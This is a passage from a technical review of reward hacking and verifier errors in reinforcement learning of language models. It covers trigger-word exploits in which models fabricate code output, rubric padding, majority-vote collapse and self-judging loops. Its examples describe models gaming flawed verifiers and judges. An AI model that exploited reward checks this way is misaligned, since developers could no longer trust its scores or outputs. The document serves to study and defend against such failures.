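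Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best validation score was 0.871, against 0.900 for real tests. A 4-billion-parameter verifier gave 0.704, still well above the untrained model's 0.487. Each result comes from one run, and the two verifiers may differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as in how many.

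How much reward noise training can tolerate also depends on the model and the training settings. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

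Results on Qwen models need extra caution. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If a model improves this much from rewards that carry no information, its tolerance of noise is little evidence about the verifier. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, so this effect is unlikely to explain Hou's results.

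### Errors the model can trigger

Researchers usually show the effect of a systematic flaw with an overoptimisation curve, which originates in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They optimised against learned reward models with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and used a separate "gold" reward model as the ground truth. As optimisation continued, the learned model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

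In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific flaws to an otherwise perfect verifier. The models' task was to add and subtract long decimals. They got about 20% right before training and about 90% after training with the verifier without the flaws.

Systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. In the most extreme version, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then got better at arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects all answers in some domain, the model can't avoid the false negatives and gets no useful signal there.

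False positives were much worse. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The models trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly, while those trained with "python" wrote code for the sum and then made up its output.

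Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain trigger t

The true advantage is the one a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are better than the others in their group, and negative if they are worse. The outcome depends on this and on how common the trigger is before training:

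| Trigger before training | Answers with the trigger are better | Answers with the trigger are worse |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads with right answers, and accuracy levels off | The trigger dies out |

Accuracy levels off because nearly every answer eventually contains the trigger and scores 1, which leaves no learning signal.

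The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When one flawed verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, accuracy levelled off. A second version accepted near misses on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because it taught the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

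Similar failures have occurred with flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a judge tended to accept standard opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another case, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The ten runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a model learns an exploit depends partly on chance.

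### Which flaws did damage in a task with an exact reward

For their access-control task, Arunkumar and colleagues used degraded rewards that are closer to the ones a developer might choose. Besides the checks for sufficient features and the decision word, they tried a recall-only reward, which counts how many of the necessary features an explanation cites. Other versions misread features at random, merged similar features into one category, or used a language-model judge. The starting model had a true reward of 0.731, and every run lasted 150 steps.

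| Reward used in training | Selection error | Its own score on training answers at the end | True reward on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.043 | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.143 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
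| Sufficient features | 0.208 | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% of features misread | 0.308 | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Decision word only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Where a cell has two figures, they come from two seeds. The judge's selection error was measured on the training distribution, and the others were measured on a separate set of test explanations.

The recall-only reward led to the same padding as the sufficiency reward, because it doesn't penalise unnecessary features either. The number of features per explanation rose from 6.1 to 7.4. With the sufficiency reward, it rose from 6.0 to 7.5 on one seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 on the other.

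Random misreading also lowered the true reward. This is consistent with the results on noise tolerance because the error rate applies to each of ten features separately, so at 15% the verifier misreads at least one feature in 80% of explanations. This failure is visible in the noisy reward, which fell further than the true one. With the sufficiency reward, however, a developer who watched only the training score would have thought the run was going well.

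The decision-word reward had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency reward, because it soon stopped giving any learning signal.

A reward can also work when its scores are far off. In one version, the verifier used a copy of the access-control policy with one rule missing. On two seeds, it scored the trained explanations at only 0.619 and 0.458, although their true rewards were 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as after training with the exact reward. The verifier still ranked the explanations nearly correctly, and GRPO learns almost entirely from the ranking.

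Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

The formula estimates damage as β × s × u, where damage is the loss in true reward compared with exact-reward training, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The fitted β is 1.81 for rewards that score answers too high on average and 0.77 for rewards that score them too low. On the first sufficiency seed, s was 0.208 and u was 0.55, so the formula gives 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.20. For the decision-word reward it gives about 0.08, half the actual 0.16, so a model can evidently still drift when few training steps give a signal.

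The formula fits the first set of runs, but its constants don't carry over to other setups. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency reward always did some damage, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Most of this variation remains unexplained, but one test showed that the model's starting ability matters. Giving a weak starting model more supervised training first raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, presumably because the better model was more able to exploit the reward.

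### Rubrics and padding

Padding also appears in open-ended tasks, where developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

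Every 25 steps, the study measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, which suggests exploitation. The rising share of mistakes among new credits doesn't show this on its own, because the share also rises if the model stops making real progress while the number of mistakes stays the same. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support this reading. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one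 training run, though Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on medical questions with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

The weak judge made ordinary mistakes. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, and the stronger judge made the same kinds about one-seventh as often. So the models seem to have produced more of the answers that the weak judge already wrongly credited, rather than finding new ways to exploit it.

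Using a stronger judge didn't fix flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with that judge, panel members using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

In a sample of 500 questions, about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The sufficiency reward has much the same imbalance. A second judge with the same rubric wouldn't correct this imbalance, whether it selected the drafts or scored the refinements.

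### Repeatable errors that did not spread

Some verifier errors are perfectly repeatable and still do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with about a hundred newer tests per task. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so their errors can't average out over repeated attempts.

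The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks than the model trained with the newer tests. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. About half of the false positives were programs with real bugs, so the newer tests being too strict doesn't by itself explain the small effect.

Zhang's results suggest that the model had no general trick to learn. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share of the rewarded answers didn't grow over 400 steps. Each bug worked only on its own task, while the word "Certainly" worked on every question. Zhang's experiments cover only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might find a trick that works across tasks.

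Results on harder programming problems are less reassuring. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 competition problems, once with weaker tests and once with better ones. Among programs written by a similar-sized model, 61% of those that passed the weaker tests were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed the better tests. On 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, training with the weaker tests lowered the share solved on a single attempt from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with the better tests raised it to 39.4%.

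The 2.4-point difference amounts to fewer than three problems, so it is weak evidence on its own. With ten attempts per problem, the gap was clearer, at 57.1% against 64.8%. Weak tests seem to matter more here than in Zhang's experiment, possibly because of the kind of error they make. Competition problems require fast programs, and weak tests often accept slow ones that try every possibility. That approach can be used on many problems, so a model can learn it as a habit. The weaker tests also rejected more correct programs, so false positives may not account for the whole gap.

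He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own answers, which lowered its single-attempt score from 38.5% in all three versions of the experiment. Training on answers that passed the better tests did the least harm, lowering the score to 36.0%, compared with 32.8% for randomly chosen answers and 34.0% for answers that failed.

### Fitting the tasks or fitting the verifier

A gap between training and held-out rewards can be mistaken for overfitting to the verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, when the training reward was 0.595. By step 500, the training reward had reached 0.752 and the held-out reward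 had fallen to 0.539.

The same verifier scored both sets of tasks, so an exploit that worked generally would have raised the reward on both. The gap shows that the model was overfitting to the training tasks. Reading the answers Tan had logged for five held-out tasks revealed evidence of exploits. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned zero. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, because the mistakes were in the specifications.

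Held-out tasks can't reveal an exploit if the same flawed verifier scores them. In Tan's run, the held-out reward at step 430 would have looked impressive even if most of the accepted programs had exploited the verifier.

### Which errors make overfitting likely

A model is most likely to overfit to the verifier when the verifier wrongly rewards something the model can do on many different questions, such as padding answers, using stock phrases or giving empty answers. A bug that passes the tests for a single programming task is less of a risk because it doesn't carry over to other questions. The risk is higher if the model already produces the rewarded behavior fairly often, and if real successes are too rare to compete with it.

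The worst case is also worse in training than in selection. With an uninformative verifier, best-of-N is only as accurate as picking an answer at random, as happened with the format-only verifier. If the verifier scores bad answers higher, best-of-N can still only select answers the model already writes. Training can make the model give a bad answer every time. The "python" runs started at about 20% accuracy and ended near zero, and switching to a better verifier afterwards wouldn't by itself restore the weights.

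Using the verifier to select drafts too could matter most for exploits that start out rare. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers disappeared when they came with worse answers. Selection puts such a trigger into more prompts, where refinements can copy it, and this could make it common enough to persist when it would have disappeared under plain GRPO. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments puts a selected draft in the prompt. Testing it would only require adding iGRPO's drafting stage to the word-trigger runs.

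## When the model supplies its own reward

The flaws in an external verifier usually stay the same while the model learns. When the model produces the reward itself, each update changes the reward as well as the answers, so a mistake in the reward can grow. Developers accept this risk because such rewards need no reference answers. The rewards can come from agreement among the model's answers, its confidence in its own tokens, or its verdicts when prompted to grade. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

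### Rewarding the commonest answer

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each question, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A program counts the final answers and treats the commonest one as correct.
3. Every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
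4. The optimiser computes advantages and updates the model, as it would with a real verifier.

This is reward reuse in its tightest form, because one count selects an answer and then rewards every copy of it.

Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers 15% of the time. A group of 20 answers in these proportions contains nine copies of the wrong answer, eight of the right one and three others. The wrong answer wins the vote, so under GRPO its nine copies each get an advantage of +1.11, and the other eleven answers, including all eight correct ones, each get −0.90.

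To see where this leads, assume that each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and that every group matches the current shares:

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 14 points |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 22 points |
| 5 | 69% | 22% | 47 points |
| 10 | 89% | 8% | 80 points |

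GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the late stages worse. When 89% of the samples give the wrong answer, each sample with a different answer gets an advantage of about −2.8.

Real groups vary, so the right answer can still win some votes. With 16 samples per group and the starting shares, the wrong answer wins the vote in about 59% of groups and the right one in about 41%, so a few lucky groups early on could shift the model toward the right answer. Once the wrong answer's share reaches 55% and the right one's 33%, the wrong answer wins in about 83% of groups.

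### The collapse proposition

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition. Let y* be the policy's most probable answer to question x. If the reward is 1 for the most common sampled answer and 0 for any other, gradient ascent on the expected reward drives π(y* | x) to 1, whether or not y* is correct.

The proof follows the logarithm of that probability. Only y* earns any reward, so a small step with learning rate η raises log π(y* | x) by about

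η · π(y* | x) · ‖∇ log π(y* | x)‖²

This amount is never negative, and the logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0, so the sequence converges. The next claim in the published proof is that the limit is 0, which doesn't follow from convergence alone. The gap is easy to fill, because the increase is 0 only when the probability is 1.

The proposition makes the simplifying assumptions that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer and that the most common answer in the sample is always the policy's most probable answer. The second assumption holds for very large groups, but as the example shows, it often fails in groups of 16 when two answers have similar probabilities. So the proposition describes the direction in which training tends to move the policy, but the most probable answer can still change by chance early in training.

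### The model that answered 0

A neural network can collapse more badly than the proposition describes because it shares its parameters across questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on a single output.

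In two published answers from step 846, the model works out the correct result but gives 0 as its final answer. One question asks how much sucrose a solution needs, and the model's working reaches the correct amount, 68.4 grams. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the working reaches the correct expression. Both answers earned the full reward because the rest of the group had also answered 0.

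Before training, 0 was probably not the model's most common answer to either question. If each question had collapsed separately, each would have ended on its own most common answer. A network can instead learn one answer that wins every vote, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues had already used "0" as their example of how a model might do this. Once the whole group agrees, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not move the model out of this state.

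Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that much of the harm comes from the label changing as the model changes. They replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept these false labels fixed throughout training. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science when trained with majority voting. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the training sets differed in size and at least 30% of the fixed labels were right. Still, with fixed labels, a model that answers 0 to every question is rewarded only where the label is 0.

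### Why accuracy often rises first

The same process helps when the right answer starts out as the most common one. If the two shares in the example were swapped, the right answer would have 89% after ten updates. Majority-vote training therefore tends to raise the accuracy of a single answer to that of a majority vote.

In Hou's GSM8K samples, a single answer is right 21% of the time. If the model's answers to each question collapsed onto the most common one, that would rise to about 45.5%, the accuracy of the majority vote. But on almost a third of all questions, the collapse would eliminate a right answer that a good verifier could have found among the 32 samples. This estimate treats each question separately, so the results could be better if what the model learns from one question helps it answer others.

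In practice, the gains can match those from true labels. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models on maths problems without using the answers, and compared them with models trained by GRPO on the true answers. On MATH-500, they report:

| Model | Untrained | Majority-vote reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
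| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

These models could already solve many of the problems, so their votes were probably often right. The picture changes on harder questions. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, report results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on the test questions themselves, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers. On MATH-500, majority voting raised accuracy from 59.1% to 80.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from true answers. On AIME 2024, it raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, about a quarter of that gain. (The runs with true answers could partly memorise them, so they are a generous upper bound.)

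The AIME run also shows how misleading the reward can be. With majority-vote labels, agreement within groups rose much faster than with true labels and soon approached its maximum. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The rewards were nearly perfect even though the model got fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

It is less clear which models benefit. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training on mathematics. In their tests, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths as its training reward rose, although it gained four points in the table above. The two studies used different problems, optimisers and test procedures. Training length may matter too, since Zhang, Yao and colleagues also saw majority voting collapse as training went on.

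A model's earlier training can greatly affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Under the majority-vote reward, only the versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially. The best one had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The better-prepared models' reasoning supported their answers more often, and their training reward took longer to level off. They probably improved more because their majority votes were right more often, but the measurements don't cover this.

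### Rewarding confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being sure. Self-certainty, for example, compares the model's prediction at each token with a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary:

reward = average over tokens of KL(uniform ‖ model's prediction)

The reward is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The formula doesn't refer to the question or the final answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Co-rewarding* (2025) that a model can therefore earn a high reward by writing repetitive strings, because each repetition makes the next token easier to predict.

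Confidence rewards can also help at first, since models tend to be more confident in answers they get right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with self-certainty as the reward, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 72.4% to 80.2%. But in the longer runs by Rahman and colleagues, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Even the maths-trained Qwen model, which stayed stable under majority voting on maths, collapsed after about 200 steps. This makes sense, because a majority vote at least requires a final answer that other samples share.

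### How much exploration prevents collapse

An obvious remedy is to reward variety, and Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much is needed. They model a single question with n possible answers. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. The score (logit) that determines the probability pᵢ of answer i then changes at the rate

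pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S is the chance that two samples agree. The first term raises answers that are more popular than average, and the second lowers any answer whose share is above 1/n. The outcome depends on c:

- If c is below 1/n, the policy almost always collapses onto the answer that led at the start.
- If c is between 1/n and n/(4(n−1)), the outcome depends on the starting policy.
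- If c is above n/(4(n−1)), even a collapsed policy spreads out again.

For ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. In the middle range, the strength needed depends on how far the leader has got. If one answer leads with share M below one half and the others are equal, preventing collapse requires

c > n/(n−1) · M(1−M)

which is 0.18 for a leader with 20% and 0.27 for one with 40%. Exploration is therefore cheapest before any answer has a large lead.

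The majority-vote reward needs much more exploration than the agreement reward, because it gives the most common answer the full reward even when the vote is close. With ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority-vote reward, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward at the same group size. A setting that works for one reward may therefore have no effect with the other. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse.

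They also study a bonus for rare answers. If developers add it to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its coefficient must exceed

1 / log(G − 1)

for groups of G answers, or 0.37 for G = 16. This is easy to check near collapse for a bonus equal to the coefficient times minus the log of an answer's frequency. Suppose 15 answers agree and one differs. The majority earns 1 more from the vote, while the odd one out earns log 15 times the coefficient more from the bonus, and log 15 is about 2.7. If the bonus comes after the division, the coefficient must be two to three times larger.

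Exploration can keep the right answer available for something else to select, but it doesn't help the model find that answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that treating all answers alike during exploration preserves their order, so in the 45–40 example the wrong answer would stay ahead. Above the upper boundary, the simplest version ends with the model guessing at random among all n answers.

Their experiment with ordinary written solutions fits this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with majority voting and the bonus, applied before the division. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it made single answers less accurate than plain majority voting did. It may therefore help a developer who can later apply a reliable verifier, but it is a poor choice for one who will use single answers.

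### A second wording and a slower teacher

Co-rewarding takes the label from somewhere other than the answers it scores. It comes in three versions:

- **Second wording.** The model answers both the original question and a paraphrase of it. The majority answer to each one is the label for the other.
- **Slow teacher.** A second copy of the model supplies the majority-vote labels. Its weights are a moving average of the policy's weights, which follows the policy quickly at first and more slowly later.
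- **Both.** The slow teacher answers both wordings, and its labels cross over in the same way.

The second wording would help in the 45–40 example if the wrong answer's lead came from the phrasing. If the right answer leads on the paraphrase, it becomes the label for the original question, while the wrong answer becomes the label for the paraphrase. The two updates push in opposite directions, so neither lead reinforces itself. If the wrong answer leads on both wordings, the method behaves like an ordinary majority vote. A model that answers 0 to every question would still get full reward.

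The slow teacher protects better against that last trick. When the policy first answers 0, the teacher's label is still the old majority answer, so 0 gets no reward. The policy can start to get reward for 0 only if it keeps giving that answer long enough for the habit to carry over into the teacher's weights. But the teacher starts as a copy of the same model, so if the majority answer is wrong at the start, the teacher's label is wrong too.

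Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report these scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH. The last column averages the four benchmarks:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 31.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 58.6 |
| Second wording | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 60.3 |
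| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 60.3 |

The first two versions match training on true answers on average, but mainly because of GSM8K. The untrained model solves only 28% of those grade-school problems, which is suspiciously low for a model that solves 72% of MATH-500, so much of the GSM8K gain probably comes from learning to present answers properly. On AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, all three versions scored slightly below plain majority voting. Across the maths experiments, Co-rewarding beat earlier self-generated rewards by an average of 3.3 points, and by 7.5 points on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Its training curves also stayed stable where those of the other methods collapsed, which may matter more than the final scores if a developer has no labelled data for deciding when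 to stop training.

Other remedies still rely on the policy alone for the label. Yang, Xia and colleagues weight votes by confidence and give less weight in training to groups with very few distinct answers. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 from 51.6% to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% it reached when trained with true answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead score the steps within each solution. Their reward, CoVo, is based on which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability after each step. It is high when that answer matches the solution's own final answer early and keeps matching it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two matched at 82% of the steps in correct responses and 24% in incorrect ones. Despite this large difference, training with CoVo beat majority voting by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on MATH-500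 in the three models above. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also report that CoVo's reward stayed accurate for longer during training. But if every sample gives the same answer, every step matches it and the consistency score is perfect. A bonus for unlikely tokens is meant to keep the model from reaching that point.

### The model as its own judge

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. For essays or advice, a developer can instead ask the model to grade its own work, an approach named after *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues note, written verdicts take a lot of computation to generate, so developers mostly collect them between rounds of training and then use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model's own scores determine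 which answer is preferred, so if it scores the worse answer higher, DPO trains it to favour that answer.

A model that judges its own writing may show self-preference, scoring it higher than an independent grader would. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found limited evidence of models preferring their own answers to those of people and other models. A general preference of this kind doesn't affect the methods in this section, because all the candidates come from the same model and their scores rise equally. Self-preference does harm when the judge favours some of the model's answers over others for bad reasons, such as a familiar style. The model then has the same blind spot as writer and judge, and training reinforces it.

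Pan and colleagues had one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, write and judge in the same conversation, without any training. They started from 23 college application essays written by people. The model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay, repeating this cycle five times. Three human graders then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

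With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The model's scoring preferences alone don't explain the GPT-3.5 result, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the conversation stayed close to the human scores. The conversation had the most effect when the author and judge saw the same part of it. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when each role saw one previous round, and larger when each saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

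These are 2023 models, and current ones are much better judges, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. The experiment never had one model judge another's drafts, so it doesn't show whether a different judge would also have been affected by the shared conversation. But it gives a reason to score each draft in a fresh context, even when no other judge is available.

Self-judgement can also work very well if something outside the loop has shaped it. For example, Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model learned to grade from a separate verifier.

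### How far iGRPO differs

iGRPO's fixed reference answer reverses the signs that matter in the group of 20 from the 45–40 example. The eight right answers get an advantage of +1.22, and the nine copies of the popular wrong answer get −0.82, however popular it becomes. If the reference itself is wrong, the model may learn the wrong answer, but the error doesn't spread to other references as the model changes. The GPT-5 judge in iGRPO's ablation is also outside the loop, since training doesn't touch its weights.

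The drafts come from the policy, so the model's mistakes still affect the prompts it trains on. Selecting drafts with the verifier limits this effect. With four drafts and the same starting shares, iGRPO would put the right answer in the prompt 87% of the time. A majority vote would put the right answer there 44% of the time and the popular wrong answer 53% of the time.

A majority vote would do even more damage if it also scored the refinements. Suppose the model copies the draft's answer half the time and otherwise answers as before. The draft's answer would then win the vote among four refinements about 85% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A model that always copied would earn the full reward on every question, since its refinements would all agree. With the external verifier, the same model would earn 0.87 on this question and much less on harder ones. No published experiment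 has combined iGRPO's drafting stage with a majority-vote reward, but judging by these numbers, the combination would probably collapse faster than majority voting alone.

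## What accumulates over many rounds

iGRPO discards a draft's score after selection. Many self-improvement loops instead keep a change because of its score and compare later changes with it on the same tasks, so selection errors can build up from round to round. Errors can also build up when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own outputs, using the same reward to select them each time.

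### Loops that rewrite an instruction

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this build-up in loops where Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. These loops edit the prompt and never change the model's weights. Each one starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question.", and repeats three steps 20 times:

1. The model sees its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
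2. A program scores each version on a fixed selection set of n questions.
3. If the best version scores higher than the current instruction (the incumbent), the loop adopts it.

Greedy acceptance means adopting anything that scores better. Hu and Tang measured true progress on 600 held-out questions for each of three tasks: TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and GSM8K.

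Measurements of a change are very imprecise when the selection set is small. The standard error of a measured gain is √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v describes how much two instructions' results differ from question to question. In these runs v was about 0.03 to 0.2, so the standard error is 4 to 11 points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

Most rewrites were also harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions beat the current one, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 7. The loop adopts the rewrite only if the error exceeds +7, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 10.7 points, so the loop records an average gain of 3.7 points for a change that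 lowers accuracy by 7.

### The selection model

Hu and Tang write the measured gain of version k as

Δₖ + c + ηₖ

where Δₖ is its true gain. The error c is common to all four versions, because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same questions, and ηₖ is the version's own error. If the true gains have standard deviation s and the versions' own errors have standard deviation e, the best of the four overstates its gain on average by

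1.03 · e² / √(s² + e²)

The constant 1.03 is the average maximum of four standard normal draws. If s is 7 points and e is 6.8 points, which is plausible for 16 questions, the overstatement is 4.9 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.7 points and the overstatement falls to 0.4 points. This overstatement is the optimizer's curse for one round, before the loop decides whether to adopt the version. Adopting only versions that appear to be improvements increases it, as in the example above.

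For changes adopted in the first round, the model predicted the average overstatement of gains closely. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, it was 3.2 points and the model predicted 3.8. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points, but the model predicted 7.0.

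### The pre-registered results

Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses in writing and ran new loops with eight seeds per setting. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The excess score is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy:

| Model and task | Held-out gain, n = 16 | Held-out gain, n = 256 | Excess score, n = 16 | Excess score, n = 256 |
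|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but there was no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

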